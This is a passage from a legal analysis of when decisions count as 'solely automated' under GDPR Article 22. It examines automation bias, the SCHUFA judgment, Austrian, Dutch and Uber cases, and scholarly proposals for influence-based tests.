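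Green's evidence is mostly about whether human review improves outcomes, but the applicant's rights under Article 22 depend on whether a person made the decision, not on how good it was. Green also reads the European guidance too strictly when he takes it to require reviewers to disagree routinely with the system. The Working Party's wording could leave room for a reviewer who weighs each case and seldom disagrees.

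### Proving who decided

Several German legal scholars have gone beyond the weaknesses of oversight to question the structure of the law itself. In *Automation Bias in Public Administration*, Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024) argue that the division between fully automated decisions and human ones does not hold up. The law values human decisions because it expects them to be fair and of good quality, and they argue that a person who relies excessively on a machine's proposal no longer performs that function. At worst, the system can leave decisions worse than they would have been without it. Ruschemeier and Hondrich propose four steps against automation bias in institutions.

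Their description of the problem is convincing. When the loan officer moves from 58 to 48 after seeing the score, the decision is partly hers and partly the software's, and calling it simply human or simply automated loses information. But the law often draws a line through something that varies by degree. A speed limit does this without implying that driving slightly faster is a different kind of activity. The division between human and automated decisions could also survive, provided the line is in a sensible place and someone can tell which side a case falls on.

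*The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector* describes current law as covering only fully automated decisions and excluding any that involve a human at any stage. Regulators reject that reading, but it fairly describes what happens if nobody can show that the human's involvement was token.

Laux and Ruschemeier write that proving from outside that a human actually made a decision is "almost impossible". A single case will rarely show automation bias, because researchers normally detect it by comparing many decisions, and repeating the original process as an experiment would take a great deal of time and money. They consider expert testimony the most realistic option. A psychologist could examine the working conditions, the information that reviewers received, and the time stamps on their decisions. This evidence would show whether the procedure made deference likely, but not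 whether the employee deferred when she refused the woman with 41 points.

They also point out that nobody may know the correct result. In their example, a company invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% minimum that the system's provider has set for fairness. Yet the employer's overseer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not simply adopt the provider's figure. If the right answer is in dispute, so is the claim that the overseer gave the machine too much weight.

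That problem is more serious for the AI Act than for Article 22. A regulator applying Article 22 needs to show only that no one assessed the case, not that the score was wrong or that the employee trusted it too much. An employee who passes on a score without reading it has not assessed the case, even if the score is correct. Records of how quickly employees decided, which documents they opened and whether they copied their reasons may be enough to show this in the worst cases, but will leave many others uncertain.

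When it is unclear whether an employee assessed a file or deferred to the system, the outcome depends on who has to prove it. If regulators strictly applied the organisation's duty to demonstrate compliance, a bank that could not show how its employees assessed files would have to treat its refusals as solely automated. In practice, someone must first persuade a regulator or court to investigate, and a rejected applicant may know only that an employee's name is on the letter. If the regulator or court then accepts the bank's description of its procedure, the applicant bears the consequences of the uncertainty.

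Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that an organisation can fulfil the AI Act's human oversight duties and make its reviewers aware of automation bias, yet still be taking solely automated decisions under Article 22. They rely on the SCHUFA judgment, in which the Court of Justice looked at how heavily the lender's final decision drew on the credit score. On their reading, a decision can be solely automated even if the reviewer has the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise.

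## How courts and regulators have judged the weight given to a score

Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of SCHUFA depends on a few short paragraphs in which the Court of Justice looked at what usually happened to people with a low score. The Court did not discuss what the bank employee could see or do, which is the starting point of the regulators' guidance. Courts and authorities have since differed in how far they follow the judgment.

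### A credit agency that left the decision to the bank

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies banks and other businesses with information about consumers' creditworthiness. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the company calculates a score that predicts, for example, whether someone will repay a loan. It does this by grouping the person with others who have similar characteristics and assuming she will behave as they did. SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman, identified as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan.

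OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not say which factors it had used or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

If that was right, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA, and OQ could not demand meaningful information about the logic behind her score. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

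The Wiesbaden judges doubted SCHUFA's position because, in their view, the score normally determines whether a lender offers a contract and on what terms. They also saw a gap in the law, since SCHUFA would not have to explain the score if it took no decision, and the lender could not explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it. They therefore asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court answered on 7 December 2023 that it is.

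### Paragraph 48

The Court considered the conditions of Article 22 one at a time. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. It dealt with "solely" in a single paragraph, finding the condition met because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's activity was profiling and the Wiesbaden court had described the score in its question as produced by a computer. The Court did not ask at this point what anyone at the bank had done.

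The Court considered the weight of the score only under the last condition, which requires legal or similarly significant effects. In paragraph 48 it noted the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected the applicant at least significantly. The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 where the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

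The Court supported this by arguing that if the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal were the only decision, an agency could calculate scores that settle who gets credit while evading all of Article 22's requirements. The Court left open whether the bank's refusal might also fall under Article 22. Even if it did, the bank would generally lack the information that the applicant was entitled to.

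SCHUFA's scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 covers it. The only possible basis for an exception was a German provision on credit scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this provision qualified, because it regulates how businesses use a score, not how an agency produces it. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

The Working Party's guidelines consider the reviewer's influence when assessing whether a decision is solely automated. The Court instead considers the weight of the score under "decision" and "effects", and uses "solely" to describe how the score was produced. Practically any score that a computer calculates from personal data meets that requirement, so an outsider is left to examine how heavily the lender relies on the score.

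In the loan example, the regulators would ask whether the bank's employees had the authority to lend and whether they considered the files. The Court would presumably start from the 970 refusals among the 1,000 applicants with low scores. That 97% refusal rate seems to fit "almost all cases", whatever authority the employees had.

### What the Court did not decide

When a national court asks the Court of Justice for an interpretation, the national court supplies the facts, and the Court of Justice does not look for others. Paragraph 48 of the SCHUFA judgment refers to the factual findings of the Wiesbaden court, and the rest of the judgment contains no figures on lending. SCHUFA and several governments submitted observations, but no bank did. SCHUFA had tried to stop the reference, arguing that it had already given OQ enough information and erased the score. The Court replied that questions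 about EU law are presumed relevant.

The Court therefore accepted the finding of "almost all cases", and another national court could hear evidence about another lender and reach a different finding. If that lender often approved people with low scores, the reasoning in paragraph 48 would not cover it. The same score could then be a prohibited decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank but only information when it sends it to another.

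The Court also did not say how much reliance is enough. In the English text, the lender "draws strongly" on the score and the score plays a "determining role", which may not mean the same thing. A score that changes the decision on one loan application in five has a strong influence on lending, but few people would say that it determines who gets a loan. The German text doesn't help much, because it uses *maßgeblich* in both places, and that word can mean either "significant" or "decisive".

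The judgment also does not say how to prove that a lender relied on a score. The Court recalled that an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's principles, but it was then discussing what a national law on scoring must respect. This matters in practice because the prohibition applies to SCHUFA, which knows its scores, while only the bank knows how many applicants with low scores it accepted, and why.

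Like a low override rate, a high refusal rate does not show what caused the decisions. The Court wrote that a low score "leads" to refusal, which assumes that the score was the cause. It could assume this because the Wiesbaden court had already found that the score normally determines what lenders do. A court without such a finding would have to establish for itself that the score influenced the decisions rather than merely matching them.

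SCHUFA arguably does not cover a bank's own score, though Austria's highest administrative court did not read the judgment that narrowly when it dealt with a similar situation two weeks later. The argument for the narrow reading is that the Court of Justice tied its point about evasion to circumstances in which "three stakeholders are involved": the agency, the bank and the applicant. The bank in the loan example does its own scoring, so it can explain the score, and the gap that worried the Wiesbaden judges does not arise.

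### The Austrian counsellors' final say

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice, had been developing a system since 2016 to help its counsellors judge job-seekers' prospects. According to a ruling of 21 December 2023 by the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), an algorithm calculated the probability that a person would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used data that included age group, gender, nationality group, education, health limitations, care duties, previous career and the regional labour market, but left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing. The result placed the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects.

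Counsellors were to make the final decision. The service's guidelines told them to treat the result as a starting point for discussion with the job-seeker and to record any disagreement the job-seeker had with it. The service also issued instructions and ran training to keep counsellors from accepting the result without question. On paper, these measures resemble what the regulators want, and they gave the job-seeker more of a say than the Polish system did.

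The Austrian data protection authority nevertheless prohibited the system in August 2020, with effect from 1 January 2021, the day counsellors would have had to start using it. The authority accepted that the internal guidelines left the decision to the counsellors, but objected that nobody outside the service could enforce them and that some counsellors might still rely on the profile alone. It also pointed out that the service had shortened its consultations, so counsellors might routinely adopt the calculated value.

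The lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, overturned the prohibition in December 2020. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention, and found that clear rules left the decision to the counsellors. It declined to consider the point about short consultations, reasoning that whether the processing was lawful was separate from whether the service made sure staff used the system properly. On that view, evidence that counsellors defer to the score would be irrelevant to whether Article 22 applies.

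The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA judgment and then annulled the lower court's decision. It agreed with the employment service that the law gave the service a sufficient basis for using the data, including the health data, which left Article 22 as the deciding issue. It held that the calculation is itself an automated decision under that article if the probability decisively determines which group a person is placed in and this significantly affects the person. The counsellor's final say did not change this, since the lender in SCHUFA also had the final say. Separating the calculation from the decision it shapes makes no difference, as the separation may be purely formal.

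The judges then separated two questions that the lower court had treated as one. The instructions and training might justify assuming that the grouping did not rest exclusively on the algorithm, but the same evidence did not rule out that the algorithm was decisive. So the machine output can be the decision in law even if counsellors contribute something to each decision. Of everything in the cases discussed here, the judges' reasoning is the closest to a statement that a reviewer's formal position cannot settle whether the output is the decision.

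The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not decide whether the algorithm was decisive, because the lower court had made no findings about how counsellors would use the result, in particular which other factors they would consider and how much these would count. It sent the case back for an oral hearing on those points. If the algorithm turns out to be decisive, the service needs a law that permits the decision and contains safeguards. The court saw no such provision in the statute that governs the service, but left open whether another legal basis existed.

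The questions the higher court sent back are hard to answer from guidelines alone. A rule telling counsellors to consider motivation does not show how often doing so changes the group a person is assigned to. An override rate like the Polish one, despite its limits, would have been more useful. The Austrian lower court's findings concerned rules and training, and compulsory use of the system had not yet begun. A court that assesses an output's weight before the output has influenced any decisions has to infer that weight from the design of the procedure.

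### Uber and Ola before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had addressed the issue by looking at the reviewer's role. On 4 April 2023 it decided three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The court largely granted the drivers' requests to know how the companies' algorithms worked (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). As later in SCHUFA, their right to that information depended partly on whether Article 22 applied.

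In one of the Uber cases, the company told drivers it was deactivating their accounts for fraud. The drivers lost a significant part of their income, and there was no personal contact, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court rejected this on the facts and found that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

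The word "symbolic" is close to the Working Party's "token gesture", and the court's approach fits the guidelines. The court concluded that there had been no real review, and it did not need to know how often Uber's staff departed from the fraud signals to do so. A court can therefore check a company's statement that people are involved, at least when it has evidence to examine. This approach would not catch a reviewer who reads the file and then gives the machine output too much weight.

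WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the Ola case lists three kinds of output: a fraud probability score, an earning profile and the allocation of rides to drivers. The effect on drivers was a large part of the argument. As the Dutch data protection authority later summarised the rulings, the companies' automated decisions affected how much work drivers got and therefore their income, or consisted of serious accusations that could lead to the loss of their taxi licence. It also mattered that the decisions came one after another, each with financial consequences. Daily low rankings cost a driver a good part of his wages, even though each one may cost him only a single fare.

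The appeal court had ordered Uber to disclose which factors it took into account and how it weighted them overall, so that drivers could challenge their deactivations. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, by the drivers' union ADCU, which was on the winning side, reports that the Amsterdam district court later found that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers. Eurofound dates that ruling to October 2023. The dispute shows that outsiders may have to go to court more than once to learn what role an algorithm played.

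### The Dutch authority's advice on tax returns

In 2024 the Dutch state secretary responsible for taxation asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether the tax office needed new legislation for software that selects tax returns for a manual check. The authority answered on 10 October in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It had not investigated the tax office, so the advice covers the law and not how officials behave.

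The authority followed SCHUFA in reading "decision" broadly, and wrote that the term covers any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual. Like the Court, it considered the weight given to the score when discussing whether the effects were significant. It reasoned that a credit score has significant effects if the bank almost always follows it, because the score then in effect determines whether someone gets credit. It did not turn this into a general rule about how far officials may rely on a computer.

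Instead it kept human involvement as a separate step between the system's decision and its consequences for the person, the timing rule it repeated in its 2025 letter on risk selection. To intervene meaningfully, the official must be able to judge whether the selection was right in the particular case. She must therefore know how the selection rule works and how it shapes the final decision, and the organisation must be able to account for this if the person goes to court.

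The authority applied this to the tax office. In one of its examples, a rule selects first-time home owners because they often make mistakes in their returns. The official who checks a selected return at least finds out whether the assumption holds for this taxpayer, and any correction she makes is based on the facts she found, not on the taxpayer's profile. The authority concluded that an assessment after such a check falls outside Article 22, unless the official does not know exactly how the selection rule works. It contrasted this with a home visit, where the decision is solely automated if in reality only the computer decides who gets one and the official is unfamiliar with the rule.

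This works well for tax because the official can check whether the home owner claimed too much. A loan officer who looks into a score of 41 can check whether the late payments happened, but not whether the woman will repay. Likewise, a counsellor cannot verify a job-seeker's prospects. For such predictions, the facts do not replace the profile in the way the authority describes, and an official who knows exactly how the score works may still follow it because she has nothing better to go on.

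The requirement to know the rule is also a formal criterion that a deferential reviewer can meet. But the authority's account has one advantage over an inspection of powers and training. It names a task (finding out whether the assumption holds for this person) that an official has either done or not done.

The advice also covers effects that later checks do not remove. Selection for a check does not by itself affect a taxpayer significantly, even though answering questions takes time. But the effects could become significant if selection in one year automatically led to selection and a full check in the following years. Even if officials handled each return impeccably, the software would expose the taxpayer to a much higher chance of corrections and investigations than his neighbour. The authority says the tax office should change or drop selection rules that have this effect.

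The Austrian and Dutch positions could lead to different results for a bank whose employees understand the score, read every file and still refuse 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. The Dutch authority's account of meaningful intervention suggests that these decisions fall outside Article 22, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof would still ask whether the score was decisive. The Dutch authority discussed tax returns at length but SCHUFA in only a few lines, so it might judge a bank differently.

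### The Uber fine of 2026

The same Dutch authority imposed the largest penalty for automated decisions so far, a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber, which it announced on 21 August 2026. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

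CNIL, the French data protection authority, cooperated in the Dutch authority's investigation of Uber and summarised the findings in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those of drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority considered these decisions solely automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". They significantly affected drivers, who cannot earn anything through the platform while their accounts are blocked.

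Uber disputes much of this. Sterling's Reuters article, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported that the decision concerns incidents from 2018 to 2022. Uber told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that people reviewed such cases before any permanent deactivation, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying that in 2021 only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings.

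*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), in the trade publication PPC Land, reports that Uber has appealed and that the authority says the company has since stopped the practice. The whole fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. Part of it is for failing to inform drivers properly, but the published account does not give the share.

The fine is a strong warning to companies that use no reviewer, but it gives very little guidance to companies that do. The authority found that nobody was involved, so it did not need to decide how much involvement would have been enough. If a fraud signal switches off an account by itself, the machine output alone determines the outcome, and the decision meets every version of the threshold. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, told the press that the decisions should have been "looked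 at first by a human being", but her statement was not a legal standard. Taken literally, it would be satisfied by a glance, whereas under the authority's own guidance meaningful intervention involves much more.

The fine also seems to leave out the decisions for which human review was most disputed. According to the CNIL, the fraud finding concerns temporary deactivations. Uber says that people reviewed fraud cases before permanent deactivations. The drivers in the Amsterdam case appear to have lost their accounts permanently, and the court called the human reviews of their cases symbolic.

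The appeal could still bring the question back. The authority found that Uber permanently removed some drivers for low ratings by computer alone, which Uber denies. If the courts accept that an employee looked at those cases, they will have to decide whether that involvement was meaningful, and perhaps how far the rating had already settled the matter. If they find that nobody looked, they can uphold the authority's finding without deciding either point.

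### How near this comes to an influence test

An influence test would judge whether a decision meets the threshold by how far the machine output determines the outcome. SCHUFA contains the core of such a test, because it treats a score that plays a determining role as a decision in itself, even when another organisation takes the last step. The Austrian ruling applied this principle within a single organisation and held that a counsellor's final say is no defence.

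But the Court of Justice reached this result by treating the agency's scoring as itself a decision. It did not reinterpret "solely", and it did not hold that a bank's refusal is solely automated whenever the bank relies heavily on a score. When a lender buys scores, the judgment mainly puts duties on the agency. Whether the lender's own refusal falls under Article 22 still depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved, the same question the Amsterdam court and the Dutch authority answered in Uber's case.

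The facts in these cases were also either fairly extreme or not yet established. Low scores almost always led to refusal, Uber's reviews were symbolic, and its automatic deactivations had no reviewer. In Austria, the relevant facts had yet to be found. None of these courts or authorities had to rule on a reviewer who departs from the score in, say, 15% of cases, or on one who reads everything and nearly always agrees. A bank with either kind of reviewer cannot tell from the case law which side of the threshold it is on.

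Later disputes may partly clarify how courts and regulators judge a score's weight. PPC Land mentions an Austrian decision of September 2025 against automated credit scoring and a Berlin judgment of August 2026, which upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. It does not report how either body assessed the score's weight.

British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it, because the judgment came after the UK left the EU's legal order. They can address a similar question under Article 22A, which makes the extent of profiling part of the test of meaningful involvement. That test is the UK equivalent of "solely", whereas the Court of Justice of the European Union did not treat the question as part of "solely".

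## Proposals to make influence on the outcome the threshold

Legal scholars were criticising the attention to the reviewer's position well before SCHUFA. Several of them would look instead at how far the person or the machine output influences the outcome. They do not all mean the same thing by influence, and three tests are possible:

- Under a weighing test, a decision is solely automated unless the reviewer in fact weighed that person's case.
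- Under a reliance test, Article 22 applies if the outcome draws strongly on the machine output, however carefully the reviewer read the file.
- Under a changed-outcome test, human involvement counts only if the organisation can show that the reviewer changes outcomes.

The weighing test is the closest to existing guidance. It keeps the regulators' conduct criteria but no longer accepts authority, training and access as signs that someone assessed the case. In practice, courts and regulators are less strict. They consider an organisation's structure, chain of approval, training and internal policies, along with the quality and timing of the human involvement, according to a case-law survey by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reported in IAPP's *Automated decision making or automated decision execution*. Of these factors, only the quality of the involvement clearly concerns what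 the reviewer did with a case. Courts and regulators also mostly look at the final stage of a process, which is a problem if the outcome depends on an earlier one.

### People whom software screens out first

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) examined processes in which software and people act at different stages, and raised five difficulties for Article 22. All five can arise in a single recruitment round, such as one in which software ranks 600 applicants and passes the top 50 to a manager, who reads those 50 applications thoroughly.

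The process as a whole includes careful human review, but 550 people got none of it. The ICO found much the same with the candidates its hiring manager barely looked at. It is also unclear whether the decision lies in the ranking, the cut-off at 50 or the manager's choice, and whether a significant effect has to occur or only has to be possible. Coming 51st may lose a strong candidate the job but make no difference to a hopeless one. The ranking can rule out people the manager would have chosen, yet a court that concentrates on the manager may never examine it.

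Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for Jotwell, a journal of legal book and article reviews, adds the example of software that estimates how much a person is willing to pay. People then use the estimate to decide on insurance, housing, credit or recruitment. The estimate falls outside Article 22 because a human makes the final decision. Hildebrandt thinks that, given automation bias, such presorting may deprive people of the human judgment that Article 22 is meant to secure.

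A later stage in a hiring process can have no influence on the outcome. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, a note by the law firm Browne Jacobson, describes a practice in which an employer invites candidates to a video interview after an algorithm has already rejected them following a test. The firm thinks this is probably unlawful, partly because the employer collects data it has no use for. An inspector who saw a test followed by an interview might mistake the process for a thorough assessment.

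Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic processes. Their argument is a reason not to apply a test only to the last step, though it doesn't commit them to any of the three tests. A weighing test would protect the 550 applicants if a court applied it to each person separately. It would do less for people whose cases are all reviewed, but not in the same way.

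The UK Home Office ran a process like that from 2015 to 2020. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes how a tool sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and the level determined how closely officials scrutinised the application. People of some nationalities waited longer and were more likely to be refused. The Home Office argued that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. It agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court had heard the case.

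Looking only at the last step also gives odd results when software handles the favourable decisions. Norway's immigration directorate automated approvals of some residence and citizenship applications and left the rest to caseworkers. Palmiotto reports that Binns and Veale think Article 22 covers favourable decisions too, because the law enforcement directive mentions adverse effects and the GDPR does not. On that reading, Article 22 would apply to applicants the software approved. It might not apply to applicants refused by a caseworker after the software did not approve them, unless a court asked how much the software's result had influenced the caseworker.

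### Finding a decision earlier in the process

Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argue that a ranking or recommendation can itself be a decision, made by software alone, even if a human makes a later one. Their example is LEGALESE, a search tool that finds similar past cases for an official deciding, for instance, whether someone should receive a welfare benefit. On the usual view, Article 22 does not apply here because only the official decides.

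Proponents rely partly on the GDPR's preamble, which says that a decision "may include a measure", and partly on the purpose of Article 22. They find it absurd that an organisation could escape the rule by adding a person to the process whose involvement has no practical consequence.

Under their test, an organisation would identify each fully automated step and consider whether that step has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Nobody would have to judge whether human involvement was meaningful. They say the Working Party never justified that requirement by interpretation. The reviewer would still matter indirectly, they argue, because the less the reviewer contributes, the more the automated step contributes to the person's position.

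This proposal is a reliance test in substance, though it predates the Court of Justice's judgment in SCHUFA. It draws on the opinion in that case of the Advocate General, who advises the Court. The Advocate General would have treated the score as a decision if the lender gave it "paramount importance".

The claim about contributions works well when the reviewer does nothing, but less well when the reviewer and the software each have good grounds for the same answer. Suppose the software recommends refusing a benefit because the claimant earns too much, and the official finds the same thing in the payslips. Either the recommendation or the official's check would have led to a refusal on its own, so the official's thorough work does not reduce the software's contribution. Davis and Schwemer don't explain whether the recommendation would have affected the claimant significantly in such a case.

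### Extending "draws strongly" beyond credit

In *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, Noguera thinks the SCHUFA judgment will probably affect other sectors that rely heavily on automated output, such as health, insurance, housing and employment. The Court's answer concerned a third party that draws strongly on a score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. An insurer, landlord or employer who buys scores fits that description. A public hospital that ranks its waiting list may not, although the Austrian ruling on job-seekers shows that judges are willing to extend the reasoning to public services. Noguera does not say how strong the reliance has to be.

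Commentators also disagree about how clear-cut SCHUFA was. Davis and Schwemer thought the human input into the bank's final decision could reasonably be called meaningful, but the Advocate General still wanted to bring the score under Article 22. Palmiotto, writing after the judgment, calls the case clear-cut because the evidence proved a lack of human discretion at the bank. She expects courts to find "determining role" harder to apply in other cases.

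If Palmiotto is right, a court could limit SCHUFA to something like rubber-stamping, and the reliance test would add little to the guidance. On the broader reading, which Laux and Ruschemeier adopt, a score could fall under Article 22 even if the bank's employees were conscientious. The text of the judgment does not settle the question, but the Court accepted a finding about outcomes as sufficient, which favours the broader reading.

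### Wagner's seven conditions

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, still focuses on the reviewer but asks for much more than authority and training. He calls a process "quasi-automated" when its human reviewer is essentially a rubber stamp, and proposes that the rules for fully automated decisions also cover such processes.

Most of Wagner's seven conditions also appear in the guidance. A process is more likely to be quasi-automated if reviewers have little time, lack qualifications or cannot see all the relevant information. Wagner also considers whether reviewers get support, including psychological support, for work that can be disturbing, and whether they have to adapt to a system that should have been designed to serve them.

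His condition on liability is more unusual. He thinks that the more legal liability a reviewer bears, the more likely it is that the organisation put her there to take the blame when the system fails. This can be true even though people in the experiments made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. Accountability probably helps a reviewer who has the time and power to check the output, but a reviewer with neither can only take the blame.

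Wagner's last condition comes closest to a changed-outcome test. Reviewers need the authority to change decisions and "should actually do so on a regular basis". If they disagree with the machine only very rarely, he considers it highly likely that they have insufficient agency.

Wagner's example of border searches shows why he wants to see results. Software uses booking records and other data to flag airline passengers, and police officers decide whom to search. In theory, officers can ignore a lead. But the force also uses the searches to check whether the software flags the right people, so even a search that turns up nothing is useful. An officer might therefore follow every lead without trusting the software. Wagner bases his claim that officers do this partly on conversations with people who know the practice. That is weak evidence, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

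### An official who reads every file and always agrees

Suppose an official decides 300 benefit claims a year, and software recommends whether to grant or refuse each one. She reads every file in full, and her decision matches the recommendation every time.

Under the weighing test, she was involved in every decision if she considered what she read. That seems right if she formed her own view, but less so if the recommendation swayed her towards the software's answer in the 20 or 30 difficult cases, because she would pass the test just as easily.

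The reliance test gives no single answer, because "draws strongly" can mean that the recommendations caused the decisions or only that the decisions match them. If the official would have decided all 300 cases the same way without the recommendations, she did not draw on them, and the test does not cover her decisions. If a court infers reliance from matching results, her complete agreement is the strongest possible evidence of it. Finding out whether the recommendations changed her decisions takes an experiment or a comparison with decisions people made without the software.

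She would fail a literal changed-outcome test because she has not changed any outcomes. Wagner's version is softer, because "highly likely" leaves room for her employer to explain why she agreed. It could still do harm if adopted as a rule, because an office that wanted to pass could encourage its staff to overturn a few recommendations each month. The American judges who often overrode a risk score mostly did worse than the score, so the extra overrides might well hurt claimants.

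The right result depends on the purpose of Article 22. If the article guarantees that a person considered each case, the careful official satisfies it whether or not she agrees with the recommendation. But the article also gives people access to the logic of a system that affects them and a way to contest its results, and a claimant may need these rights however diligent the official was. If the recommendation rests on a wrong assumption about part-time workers, the official may miss the error in every file. The Court in SCHUFA was partly concerned that the bank could not supply this kind of information. Claimants' need for these rights is a better argument for a reliance test than suspicion of reviewers who agree with the system.

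### Palmiotto's alternative to a single threshold

Palmiotto would rely less on the threshold. She writes about automation in migration and asylum, where a survey by Derya Ozkul found some human involvement in most uses. Since Article 22 covers few of these uses, Palmiotto looks at the role the output plays in the process and the fundamental rights associated with that role. Besides solely automated decisions, she distinguishes outputs used for triage, suspicion and evidence.

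In triage, software sorts cases and assigns them to staff, as in the UK's scheme for settled EU citizens, where more complex applications went to more senior officials. The main danger is discrimination. Automated suspicion goes further, because a flag leads to an investigation. From 2019 the Home Office used a tool to detect sham marriages that gave couples who wanted to marry a green or red rating. A high-risk rating could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to 70 days.

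Palmiotto does not think such a flag is a decision under Article 22, because an officer decides what to do about it, "at least formally". A reliance test might treat it as one if officers investigated nearly every flagged couple. That matters less on her approach, which requires suspicion to be reasonable and based on the individual, whoever or whatever produces it. The Court of Justice has said the same about software that screens airline passengers. Authorities must individually re-examine a positive match by non-automated means before they take any measure against the passenger, and states must give them the staff and resources to do so. EU law therefore already contains something like a weighing test, derived from the rights to privacy and data protection rather than Article 22.

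Automated evidence is output that helps to prove a fact. Canada's refugee authority withdrew refugee status from two Somali sisters after facial recognition software matched their photographs with those of Kenyan citizens. A court later found the decision unreasonable. In Germany, software estimates an asylum seeker's dialect from a recording, and the result goes into the file. People have a right to see and challenge the evidence against them. In the passenger case, the Court held that the person and the judge must be able to examine the assessment criteria and how the programs apply them. Palmiotto points out that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act provides this much transparency.

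This would help the benefit claimant, who could challenge the recommendation as evidence without proving anything about the official's habits. A Dutch court did something similar with SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that submitting a risk report on someone had a significant effect, but it declined to say whether the report met the whole definition in Article 22. It took the effect into account when it assessed the system under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

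The approach is much weaker against private companies. Rules on evidence, the right to be heard and reasonable suspicion bind public authorities, and Palmiotto invites experts in other areas of public law to develop her categories. The woman with the score of 41 has no comparable rights against a bank, and Article 22 is one of the few rules she can use. People must also know that a system exists before they can challenge its output, and the public did not know about the visa tool until 2020. Palmiotto presents her taxonomy as a complement to the GDPR, and in lending and recruitment the threshold would still provide most of the protection. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, also see human intervention as one part of a larger system of oversight. They say it is not a panacea, but they want lawmakers to understand it better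 and integrate it into the rules.

### The word "solely"

Lawyers presume that every word in a statute has a function, and "solely" would seem to have none if Article 22 applied even where a person was meaningfully involved.

Davis and Schwemer anticipate this. On their reading, the article does not cover a decision with human input, only the automated decision before it. The Court of Justice later took much the same approach to credit scores, which supports their reading. But their argument depends heavily on the meaning of "decision". They quote the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who describes a decision as taking a particular stance towards a person and distinguishes it from stages that prepare or support one. A score of 41 against a pass mark of 50 comes close to a stance, but a list of ten similar cases from a search tool does not, so LEGALESE is a harder case for their argument than credit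 scoring.

The word "solely" is easiest to reconcile with a weighing test, because if nobody weighed the case, the decision rests on the software alone. It is hardest to reconcile with a changed-outcome test, which would treat a decision as solely automated even if a person had studied the file and reached a conclusion, merely because that conclusion matched the software's. In the UK this objection is now much weaker, since a court could give some weight to reliance on the software under Article 22A without a strained reading of the text.

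Hoofnagle and colleagues observed in 2019 that, on the literal reading, much real automated decision-making appears to escape the prohibition because it supplements human judgment. The 1995 version of the rule had remained a dead letter, and they thought Article 22 might become one too. SCHUFA and the Uber fine have since shown that it need not, but the fine concerned decisions with no reviewer.

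### Classifying a process in advance

An organisation has to know whether Article 22 applies before it takes its first decision, because its duty to inform people starts when it collects their data. But it can observe a system's influence only after decisions have been made. A bank that introduces a new score in January cannot know then whether its employees will follow it in 60% or 98% of cases.

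The Advocate General in SCHUFA accepted that whether Article 22 applies depends on the circumstances of each case. Davis and Schwemer nevertheless claim that a broad reading would increase legal certainty, because it closes a loophole and removes the question of what counts as meaningful human involvement. Organisations would probably not be better off, since they would have to predict how significantly each automated step affects people.

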